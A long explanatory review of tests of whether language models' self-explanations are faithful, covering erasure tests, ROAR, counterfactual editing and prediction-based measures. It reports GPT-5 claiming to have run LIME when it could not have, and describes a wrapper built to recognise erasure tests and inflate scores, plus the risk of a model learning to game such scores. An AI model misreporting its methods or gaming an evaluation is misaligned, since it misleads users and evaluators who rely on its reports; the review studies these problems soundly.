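GPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but in several replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or as the output of a simple rule. It could not have run LIME, because it had seen only the original pair. Llama's descriptions of its method varied between replies and included word similarity, the difference between two values and setting every score to zero. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and stated that it had not run the full method.

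The researchers conclude that the models' inability to carry out a proper calculation is a root cause of the unreliable scores, but the experiment does not establish this. The models' descriptions are themselves self-explanations, and nobody checked them against the models' internal workings. Claude's descriptions were more candid, but its scores were not clearly better.

Claude's description suggests a problem with the erasure test. Claude said that fields get positive scores when the two records disagree on them and negative scores when they agree. Suppose two records of the same novel agree on title and plot but differ in price. The price would get the highest score, although the title and plot are the reasons for the match. The researchers describe removing features from the highest score to the lowest, so they would remove the price first and leave the evidence for the match in place.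 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes removing features by the size of their scores regardless of sign, which would avoid this. If Claude followed the rule it described, some of its poor results on matching pairs could come from the order of removal rather than a failure to recognise the important fields.

The same rule might explain an odd result about wrong answers. Claude's area was 0.47 higher for wrong answers than for correct ones with the zero-shot prompt and 0.48 higher with chain-of-thought, but only 0.09 higher with the in-context prompt. For GPT-5 and Llama, the difference never exceeded 0.05. The researchers interpret Claude's result as a sign that its explanations were less faithful when it was wrong, and suggest that models may invent reasons after the fact.

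But F1 is zero for any group that contains only wrong answers, because none of them are correct matches. F1 can rise only if removing features turns a missed match into a correct one. If the researchers used their usual measure, Claude's larger area means removing its top-scored features corrected many of these errors. An ordinary erasure test would count those corrections in the explanation's favour. This pattern would appear if a model wrongly rejected a pair because two prices differed, and then gave the prices the highest scores.

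### Ellmer uses the scores as a first guess

CERTA and LEMON are expensive to run on a large model because every altered record requires another query. Teofili and colleagues propose Ellmer, a method that uses the model's self-explanations to choose which features to alter.

1. The model explains its answer under each of the three prompts.
2. Ellmer takes the highest-scored features from each explanation, up to half of the fields or five words.
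3. It keeps the features that appear most often across the three lists, up to the same number.
4. If the scores of the remaining features add up to less than 0.5, it lengthens the lists and tries again.
5. CERTA or LEMON then runs as usual but alters only those features.

For the Nikon pair, the shortlist would probably include "D850" and "D750", and the outside method would measure how much each one matters by changing it. The model's own scores would no longer determine the final ranking. Using a shortlist can greatly reduce the work because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of fields. A record with eight fields has 255 combinations of one or more fields to alter, while a shortlist of four has 15.

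Ellmer's average areas were 0.03 to 0.06 with CERTA, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for CERTA alone, and 0.09 to 0.10 with LEMON, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for LEMON alone. Across the study's experiments, the outside methods alone had a small but statistically significant advantage. The gap was larger in some cases on FakER, where the area for Claude's fields rose from 0.19 with LEMON alone to 0.28 with Ellmer.

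Ellmer used up to an order of magnitude fewer tokens than the outside methods according to the paper's abstract, but one to two orders of magnitude fewer according to its results section. The two ranges overlap only at about ten times fewer. Ellmer still uses more tokens than a single self-explanation, since it needs three of them before the search begins.

These results support the usefulness of named words better than the models' own faithfulness scores do. Ellmer would be unlikely to match CERTA if the shortlists regularly left out important features. The models seem to have been reasonably good at including important features but worse at ranking them, and testing a few candidates can correct a bad ranking. Such a list is a reasonable place to start looking for the field that decided a match, though it is a poor final answer.

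Comparing the models' shortlists with random ones of the same length would show how much the models contributed. A random half of the fields would include the most important one half the time, so luck and CERTA itself could account for a good deal of the field-level results. Five random words would be a much weaker guess, because the camera records average 229 words each and five words from a pair would include any particular word only about 1 per cent of the time.

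The word-level test is less informative on long records. Removing 10 per cent of a camera pair takes out about 46 words, far more than the five that Ellmer normally ranks, and the researchers do not say how they ordered the rest. Even at the smallest removal size, some of the damage may therefore come from words that neither the model nor Ellmer singled out.

### Other tests on recent models

No erasure test of named input words appears to have been published for any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though a limited search could have missed one. The nearest later test is in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026). The model sees a multiple-choice question with a written explanation, chooses an answer and names the five words in the explanation that led to its choice. The researchers redact those words and let the model choose again or answer "insufficient". This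 closely resembles Madsen's procedure, but the question stays complete, so a model that can answer it without the explanation may keep its choice even if it relied on the explanation the first time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures whether a model's self-explanation helps another model predict how the first will behave. The predictors include GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. An explanation can help by describing a general pattern in the model's behaviour, even if it doesn't identify the words whose removal would change a particular answer.

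## How the way of removing words changes the result

Huang and colleagues deleted words, the teams led by Madsen and Doi replaced them with [REDACTED], and CERTA swaps in values from other records. The choice matters because a text with missing words is unlike almost everything a language model was trained on. The model's answer may change because the text is unusual, even if the missing words carried no evidence, or stay the same because the model can infer those words from the rest. Researchers have tried to separate these effects from the loss of evidence by retraining the model, by training it to handle gaps and by filling the gaps with fluent text. They tested words picked out by attribution methods or highlighted by people, rather than words named by a chat model, but the same problems affect tests of a chat model's words.

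### Two words, four kinds of gap

Suppose a tester removes "superb" and "moving" from the review "I laughed all the way through; the acting is superb and the ending is moving."

| Method | How the review now ends | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the acting is and the ending is. | Whether words are missing, and which |
| Marker | the acting is [REDACTED] and the ending is [REDACTED]. | Which words the markers hide, and perhaps why |
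| Neutral substitute | the acting is average and the ending is typical. | Nothing is visibly missing, but "average" is a mild criticism |
| Fluent rewrite | the acting is wooden and the ending is dull. | Nothing is missing, and the text now contains new evidence |

Deleting words leaves a broken sentence, which ChatGPT seems to have treated as a typing error in the 2023 tests. It also shortens the text, and length can itself be a clue to the label. Replacing each word with a marker keeps the length and shows where the gaps are, but the remaining text can still hint at what was removed. If a reviewer says they laughed all the way through, for example, the missing word is most likely praise.

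A neutral replacement is hard to find when the original word expressed a judgment. Another option is to try many plausible replacements and average the model's answers. Most plausible replacements for "superb" here would also be praise, so the average might barely change even if the model had relied on that word.

A fluent rewrite that replaces "superb" and "moving" with "wooden" and "dull" still reads like an ordinary review, but if the label flips, the new words may be the cause. The result shows that words in those positions can decide the label, which is weaker than showing that the original words did.

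### Why odd text matters for a fixed model

If a tester changes only the words given to a single fixed model, the change in words must have caused any change in the answer. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this but argue that the result still misleads people about what the model has learned.

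They give the example of a model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. That symbol did not appear in the training data for the task, so the model's response to it depends largely on accidents such as the model's random starting weights. If that response happens to lean towards "positive", masking a positive word will change little and masking a negative word will change a lot. Negative words will then seem more important, although the model may have learned both kinds equally well.

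People who are told that a word was important expect to learn how the model uses it as evidence, not how the model reacts to a symbol it never learned to interpret. Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each text to the training data, with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens replaced and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The choice of replacement affected how unfamiliar the inputs were to the model, but the extra training helped much more.

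### Removing features and retraining

An experiment on photographs shows how much unfamiliar input can lower a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90 per cent of each image in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

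ROAR (short for "remove and retrain") tests explanations that rank an image's pixels by importance. The tester replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with a uniform value, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on randomly damaged ones. If the ranking found important pixels, the first network should be less accurate. On three image collections, the basic gradient methods ranked pixels no better than random, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates ranked them much better.

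Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, then removed features in an order that put the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text by using mask tokens. It also dealt with redundancy, as in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the tester masks "great" and retrains, the new model can learn from "liked", so its accuracy stays high even if the original model had relied on "great" and the explanation was correct. The paper's version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the importance scores after each round, so that "liked" moves up the ranking and is masked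 next.

The experiments covered four attribution methods and eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network. A method scores 0 if removing the words it picks does the same damage as removing random words, and 100 if removing them immediately does as much damage as masking everything. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between a blank input and the real one, scored 57 for RoBERTa on sentence pairs but -14 for the LSTM. No method was best throughout, so a good result on one model and task doesn't show that a method will do well on others.

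Retraining can also distort the scores. If the tester masks "bad" mainly in negative reviews, a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, perhaps because it says "not bad at all". The retrained model can learn this clue, which makes the explanation look worse than it is. Scores can also rise without good reason, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found for images in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered maps of important pixels without consulting the model or the data. These changes could not add any information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR scores. Blurrier masks tended to score better.

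### A retrained model did not write the explanation

A self-explanation describes one answer from one model, and retraining replaces that model. Recursive ROAR can therefore evaluate only a type of model, as its authors acknowledge, not a particular trained copy. If "superb" is useful evidence in film reviews, hiding it will make the retrained classifiers less accurate whether or not the original model used it. That drop in accuracy would be better evidence of which words are useful for classifying film reviews than of whether the original model explained its own answer correctly.

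Retraining also has practical obstacles. Nine removal levels with five repeats each require 45 training runs for every way of choosing words, and the tester needs an explanation for every training text. Outsiders cannot retrain most closed models from scratch. A chat model that classifies from a prompt may also have had no training set for the task from which to remove words.

In the recursive version, each retrained model would again have to name the words that drove its classification. If retraining weakens that ability, as fine-tuning may have done to Llama 3 in Fayyaz's study, the retraining itself could cause a poor score.

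### Training one model to expect gaps

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) avoids changing the model for the test by preparing it in advance. The paper uses RoBERTa, which learned language partly by filling in masked words. RoBERTa still needs preparation because its original training typically masks about 15 per cent of a text, while an erasure test may mask up to all of it. The model may also lose its ability to handle masks while it is trained to classify.

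One fine-tuning method leaves half of each batch of texts intact and masks a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. The same model can then classify both complete texts and texts with gaps, so the tester can test its explanations without retraining it. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy on complete texts did not fall. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to learn two artificial question-answering tasks.

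Two checks tested whether masks had become normal input for the mask-trained models. The first used inputs made up only of masks, on which a model should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, but the mask-trained models did not. The second compared each network's internal activity on texts masked according to each explanation with its activity on randomly masked texts. Only the mask-trained models consistently showed no sign of unfamiliar input, though a test like this can miss a problem.

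On film-review sentences, occlusion then scored 171 and a simple gradient method 40, on the same scale as before. Scores can exceed 100 because occlusion can separate words that support a label from words that oppose it. Removing only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite label, which lowers accuracy more than masking every word does. Occlusion also has its usual advantage of measuring what the test measures.

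The method does not transfer directly to chat models, which learned to continue text rather than to fill in masks. A developer could train a chat model on texts with gaps, but the results would apply only to the retrained model. In the 2024 study, Madsen's team told the model in the prompt that [REDACTED] marks missing words. This explains the marker but does not train the model to handle it.

### Filling the gaps with fluent text

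In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) keep the tested model unchanged and replace the masked words in the text. They trained a second model, the editor, to choose replacements that make the whole text fit a given label.

1. The tested model labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens.
2. The tester masks the top 10 per cent, and the editor fills the gaps so as to suggest the model's second most likely label.
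3. The tested model labels the edited text.
4. If the label has not flipped, the tester masks another 10 per cent and repeats the process, stopping at 50 per cent.

The score is the average share of tokens masked, counting texts that never flip as 50 per cent. A lower score is better. The test used two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned on each task and a general one trained to follow instructions. The table gives the results for 200 texts per task with the smallest of three editors. KernelSHAP is related to LIME but weights the altered copies differently.

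| Tokens chosen by | Fine-tuned: film sentences | Fine-tuned: film reviews | Fine-tuned: AG News | General: film sentences | General: film reviews | General: AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Input-times-gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
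| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the film tasks, the simple gradient method and occlusion clearly beat random selection for the fine-tuned model, but the margin was smaller for the general model. On AG News, where the model sorts news items into four topics, no attribution method consistently beat random selection for the general model. With two of the three editors, random selection did marginally better than every method.

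That result is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems. With the smallest editor, only 12 to 21 per cent of the general model's AG News labels flipped, so most texts counted as 50 whichever tokens were edited. Turning a sports story into a business story presumably takes more new material than turning praise into criticism. The figures for the largest editor, GPT-J, also contradict each other. Editing random tokens flipped 17 per cent of labels, so the other 83 per cent, counted at 50, would alone bring the average to 41.5, but the published average is 39.2.

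The study also measured how odd the altered texts were, counting an altered film sentence as odd if the tested model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 per cent of the original sentences. For the general model, 93 to 100 per cent of sentences with mask tokens and 20 to 84 per cent of those with deletions counted as odd, depending on the attribution method. At most 11 per cent of sentences with the editors' fluent replacements did.

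Hardly any altered sentences counted as odd for the fine-tuned model, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient. It could also mean that the model had become worse at recognising odd text, in which case such text might still affect its answers.

The choice of replacement changed which explanations looked best. For the fine-tuned Gemma, deletion, masks and fluent text ranked the attribution methods in similar orders. For the general Gemma, the three editors largely agreed with one another, but the other replacements produced different rankings. The editors' agreement does not prove that their rankings are correct, since all three had learned the same task in the same way. Erasure tests of chat models may also depend on the replacement, because chat models resemble the general Gemma more than the fine-tuned one.

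An editor that replaces words with fluent text is given a target label and adds evidence for it, so it may find a shortcut that changes the model's classification without revealing why the original text got its label. The same editor could rewrite the words listed in a chat model's explanation, but a fair test would also need it to rewrite random words towards the same label.

### Why sufficiency suffers most

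A sufficiency test usually removes much more of a text than a comprehensiveness test does. At the settings Hase's team used, a comprehensiveness test on a 20-token sentence removes 1, 2, 4 or 10 tokens, while a sufficiency test keeps only that many. The model then has to classify fragments. "Superb moving" is no longer a review, and "Five ten" no longer contains two statements about children playing soccer that could contradict each other. The model's response to such fragments may have little to do with how it read the full text.

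*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* examined what the score measures, using human highlights on six datasets and four small models fine-tuned for each task. The researchers found no tendency for the models to do better on texts with low sufficiency losses, which would be expected if a low loss meant that the highlights were informative. BERT and GPT-Neo especially made more correct predictions on the tenth of texts with the highest losses than on the tenth with the lowest. The researchers conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding words and propose calling it "contextual impact".

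Part of that pattern may come from how the loss is calculated. In the worked example, the score is the probability of the correct label. If a model with two labels gets the full text wrong, that probability is below 0.5, so the loss must also be below 0.5. Larger losses can come only from texts the model classified correctly, whichever words are highlighted.

A comparison between models is better evidence that the score depends on more than the chosen words. With the same human highlights, the average loss of confidence was positive for BERT across the tasks but negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. This means ModernBERT was often more confident when most of the text was missing. The researchers suggest that the models may react differently to missing connecting words.

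Deleting the surrounding words and masking them gave similar scores in this study. This suggests that exactly how the words are removed matters little for small fine-tuned models, in line with the fine-tuned Gemma results. But both methods leave only fragments of the text, so both sets of scores could be misleading in the same way.

### Markers from a script and from the model

Text may be unfamiliar to a model when a script replaces the listed words with markers. In their 2024 study, Madsen and colleagues argue that the text must be familiar when the model inserts the markers itself, because the model produced it. The two methods gave similar results, so they conclude that the markers caused no problems for the lists.

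The similar results are some evidence that the script did not damage the texts in a way the model's own editing avoided. However, a model can write an unusual text when instructed to, even if it has had little training in classifying such texts. Both forms also use the same marker, [REDACTED]. If the marker made a model more likely to answer "unknown", both pass rates would rise.

The best model also differed between the two forms. On film reviews, Mistral's lists far outperformed those of every other model, but Falcon 40B did best at redaction. A more direct check would be to remove the same listed words in three ways, by deleting them, replacing them with a marker and replacing them with fluent substitutes, and see whether the same explanations pass each time.

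### What random words can correct

A random-word control corrects for the part of the effect that any gap would cause. In the invented example, removing the two named words lowered the score by 0.31, and removing two random words lowered it by 0.03. If markers lowered the score by a further 0.10 wherever they appeared, the drops would become 0.41 and 0.13, but the difference would still be 0.28.

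Subtracting the effect of random deletions fails when removing some words makes a sentence odder than removing others. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted the same share of tokens from film sentences, 20 per cent of the results were odd by the general model's measure if gradient size determined which tokens to delete, compared with 81 per cent if KernelSHAP did. If random deletions produce odder sentences than deleting the named words does, they may change more labels for that reason alone, and the named words will look less influential than they are. The named words could instead look more influential than they are if they form a phrase whose loss ruins the sentence.

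Comparing the named words with random words does not help when the model correctly fills in the missing words. It may infer "superb" from the rest of the review as easily as it infers "the", so removing either word leaves the label unchanged. The difference is then zero even if "superb" strongly influenced the original label. If a cautious model answers "unknown" whenever a marker replaces a word, removing either named or random words changes the label every time. The comparison shows that such a test is useless, but the tester still needs another way of removing words to find out whether the explanation was accurate.

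## How the scores can rise without better explanations

A text with missing words usually looks different from a complete one, so a classifier could learn to recognise an erasure test and change its answer. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a program that does this. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without lowering the classifier's accuracy. The title refers to the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

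Erasure tests of chat models also have more ordinary problems, such as answers that change from run to run, but simple controls can deal with most of these. Self-explanations have done better on tests of whether they help an observer predict the model's other answers.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

The program is a wrapper, a layer of code around an existing classifier. It contains a second model, the case detector, which Hsia's team trained to tell complete texts from the two kinds of reduced text that an erasure test produces. The wrapper then acts on the detector's verdict:

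- If the text is complete, it returns the classifier's own answer.
- If the important words are missing, it gives the original label a probability of 0 and another label a probability of 1.
- If only the important words remain, it gives the original label a probability of 1.

The detector has to identify the original label from the reduced text, because that label determines which probability the wrapper changes. With two labels, it must distinguish five cases: a complete text, and each of the two kinds of reduced text for each label.

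In their example, a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." Without the important words, the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper returns 0 instead of 0.4, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this review. When only the important words remain, the wrapper returns 1, and the sufficiency loss becomes -0.3, the lowest value possible.

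Hsia and colleagues tried this on five ERASER datasets with classifiers and detectors built from BERT. They treated the top 10 per cent of tokens from each attribution method as the explanation and trained a new detector for each combination of classifier and method. The table shows three of the datasets. The task in Evidence Inference is to judge from a clinical trial report whether a medical treatment worked, and MultiRC consists of reading comprehension questions. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, but the table shows it as a loss.

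| Dataset | Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness: original | With wrapper | Sufficiency loss: original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | LIME | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.15 | -0.14 |
| | Random | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| | Random | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| FEVER | LIME | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| | Random | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

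On Evidence Inference, the classifier's F1 score was 58.2 with and without the wrapper. In the other rows it fell by at most 0.7 points, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook a complete text for a reduced one. Sufficiency improved less than comprehensiveness because it had less room to improve. On film reviews, for example, the original classifier's average confidence was 85.8 per cent when it saw only the important words and still 77.7 per cent when those words were removed.

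Some other rows in the paper contain copying errors. The scores for attention and for a gradient method on FEVER are identical to those on Evidence Inference, and the random-word scores for film reviews match those for a dataset of yes-or-no questions. No row in the table above has such a duplicate.

### What the inflated scores prove

The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier, which gives the same answer from the same words as before. An explanation of that answer is therefore as faithful as it was without the wrapper, yet its score can be several times higher. This shows that the scores depend on how a model treats reduced texts, so two models that agree on every complete text can get very different scores for the same explanations.

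The clearest proof comes from random words, because they are chosen without using the classifier. LIME, by contrast, queries the model on texts with words missing, and a detector might intercept some of those queries. With the wrapper, random words scored 0.65 on Evidence Inference, about four times LIME's original 0.16. Someone who compared only those two scores would conclude that random words explained the model better than LIME did.

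Testing random words on the same model may not reveal that a wrapper has raised the scores. In the table, LIME's advantage over random words on Evidence Inference falls from 0.11 to 0.01 once both methods have a wrapper, which would alert a tester. But the table uses a separate detector for each method. A detector trained only on LIME's deletions might not react to random ones, and the comparison would then make LIME's words look far better than they are. The paper does not report how one method's detector treats another method's deletions.

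Hsia's team had to build the detector, train it on labelled examples and tell the wrapper what to report in each case, so their result doesn't show that language models do the same thing unprompted. They conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, which researchers compete to improve. A one-off test of a chat model that nobody has optimised for the score is less exposed to this problem, although unfamiliar text can still distort the result.

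The danger would be greater if a developer rewarded a model directly for its erasure score. The model could learn to raise its score by changing its answer whenever it sees [REDACTED], without naming better words. That would be easier than what Hsia's detector had to do, since the marker shows that words are missing.

### Other tests with the same weakness

Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which uses a separate model to evaluate the explanation. This model is trained to classify texts with randomly masked words, then used to predict the correct label from the explanation alone. Its inventors wanted to catch explanations that encode the label, such as by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

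The researchers passed this test with explanations that used only the classifier's label and a table of word frequencies. For a positive label, they listed the words in the review that were most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time, which was close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a test of written explanations has a similar flaw. The tester inserts a word into the input, as Cheah and colleagues do, but the explanation has to mention the word only if it changed the answer. A model that answers at random and repeats the entire input as its explanation gets a perfect score, because the explanation always includes the inserted word. A model could similarly name every word in an erasure test, but a control of equal length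 exposes this.

### Objections to erasure tests of chat models

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations at all. They report no experiments of their own, but each of their objections identifies something a tester should measure.

A model's answers and explanations vary between runs, so a single change of label is weak evidence that the erased words mattered. The best remedy is to run every classification several times and include a control, in which the tester resubmits the complete text and counts how many labels change. Erasure has an effect only to the extent that it changes more labels than resubmission does.

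Scores can also rise because small changes in wording, spacing or punctuation can alter a model's answer. Removing a comma, for example, may flip a label. Rerunning the unchanged text cannot measure this sensitivity, so the tester needs a version with a trivial edit, such as an extra space, in addition to the usual version with random words missing. If removing the words the model named changes no more labels than a trivial edit does, the result is little evidence that those words drove the classification.

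Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction, as the drop in ChatGPT's accuracy in 2023 suggested. A tester can avoid this by asking only for the label in one session and for the words in another. Asking for the words in a later message of the first session also avoids this, and makes it clearer that the question is about the model's own answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to the process behind its prediction. If they are right, self-explanations should often do badly in a well-controlled test, and poor results would not by themselves mean the test is faulty.

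### When 5 per cent of labels change on a rerun

Ordinary variation in a model's labels can affect the scores. Suppose a tester has a model classify 1,000 reviews as positive or negative, then repeats the test with no words removed, and 5 per cent of the labels change. Suppose also that without this variation, removing random words would change 10 per cent of the labels and removing the words the model named would change 20 per cent.

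Removing the named words should therefore change 200 labels, but 10 of them change back by chance. Among the other 800 reviews, 40 labels change by chance. The tester counts 190 + 40 = 230 flips, or 23 per cent.

| What the tester removes | Flip rate without variation | Flip rate the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5% |
| Random words | 10% | 14% |
| Named words | 20% | 23% |

A tester without controls would overestimate the effect of the named words by 3 percentage points, and would report a flip rate of 5 per cent even for words with no effect. The variation distorts the comparison with random words much less. It shrinks the difference from 10 points to 9, which makes the advantage of the named words look slightly smaller than it is.

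The benefit of repeated runs depends on how the variation is spread across reviews. If every review has the same chance of an unusual answer, about 2.6 per cent per run, taking the majority label from three runs reduces the share of labels that change on a rerun from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But if the model is equally likely to give either label on 100 of the reviews and never varies on the other 900, the share is also 5 per cent, and majority votes do not reduce it.

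The uneven pattern is probably more realistic. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which had a model classify each piece of a police log five times, explains that moderate randomness doesn't change confident answers but does change those near a decision boundary. A single flip is uninformative for texts near the boundary, so a tester can run the model 20 times and record the share of runs that give each label. A fall from 11 "positive" answers to 4 would be informative.

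Majority voting is common in ordinary classification studies. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) ran each model and prompt three times on 428 issue reports and used the label that at least two runs agreed on. It also reported how often all three runs gave the same label. An erasure study could report the same figure for the complete texts.

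Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often models acting as judges changed their verdicts when asked again. At temperature 0, the rate was 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 13 to 14 per cent for both at temperature 1. All of GPT-4.1 mini's remaining variation came from 7 of the 29 questions, and the rate on one of them was 50 per cent.

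Results vary less between runs in other set-ups. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), five open models classified websites five times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of their scores never exceeded 0.008. However, those scores are averages over whole datasets, so they would not show label changes that cancel out.

### Explanations that help predict other answers

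*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Most tasks were yes-or-no predictions about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave a company.

1. The model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
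2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts what the original model will say about the second case.
4. The predictor repeats the task with the explanation in front of it.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

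normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent, which closed 36.5 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy (10.8 of 29.6 points). This was the best result of the 18 models. The worst was 11.0 per cent, for Qwen 3 0.6B, so every model's explanations helped on average.

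Run-to-run variation does not explain most of the remaining errors. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The gain would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B, compared with 35.6 per cent from its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. Across the five model families, a model's own explanations beat the substitutes by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But around nine tenths of the gain came from information that an outsider could also provide,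 much as human highlights can do well in an erasure test.

Part of the benefit may not depend on the details of an explanation, because any confident justification might lead a predictor to predict that the answer will stay the same. Without an explanation, the predictors predicted too many changes. When the original model kept its answer, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35 per cent of the time without the explanation, but only 18 per cent of the time with it.

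The average also hides serious failures. For the ten models in the paper's table of such cases, between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

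### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 72-year-old patient who has chest pain during exercise, high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Its explanation gives the patient's age and chest pain as the main reasons. When a tester removes both details, the model still predicts heart disease because of the cholesterol and blood pressure, so the explanation fails the erasure test.

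The same explanation could help a predictor when the next patient has the same cholesterol and blood pressure but is 45 and has no chest pain. A predictor that knows how much weight the model gives to age and chest pain may correctly expect the answer to change. Erasure only removes evidence, whereas this patient's record contains evidence against heart disease.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such conflicts arise even among tests that use the same kind of explanation. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with infidelity, which measures how well an explanation's word scores predict changes in the model's output. In their view, "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about a model, and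 each test measures the accuracy of a different claim. The choice of test should therefore depend on the explanation's purpose, such as telling a rejected loan applicant the principal reasons for the decision.

An explanation can also identify an influential word without helping anyone predict the model's next answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and had GPT-5 mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. An attribution method, not the models themselves, chose the words and sentences used as explanations.

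| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | -1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's short explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model correctly answered Arthur Woolf. The word-level explanation was "Arthur". Removing that word from the passage might well have changed the answer, but knowing that it mattered doesn't help predict the answer to an unrelated question.

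Longer explanations may have raised the scores partly by revealing more of the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for the predictor contain the questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore give the predictor facts it needed for the second question. Even a random sentence improved its predictions of Llama 3's answers by 4.5 points, but the most influential sentence improved them by 16.9.
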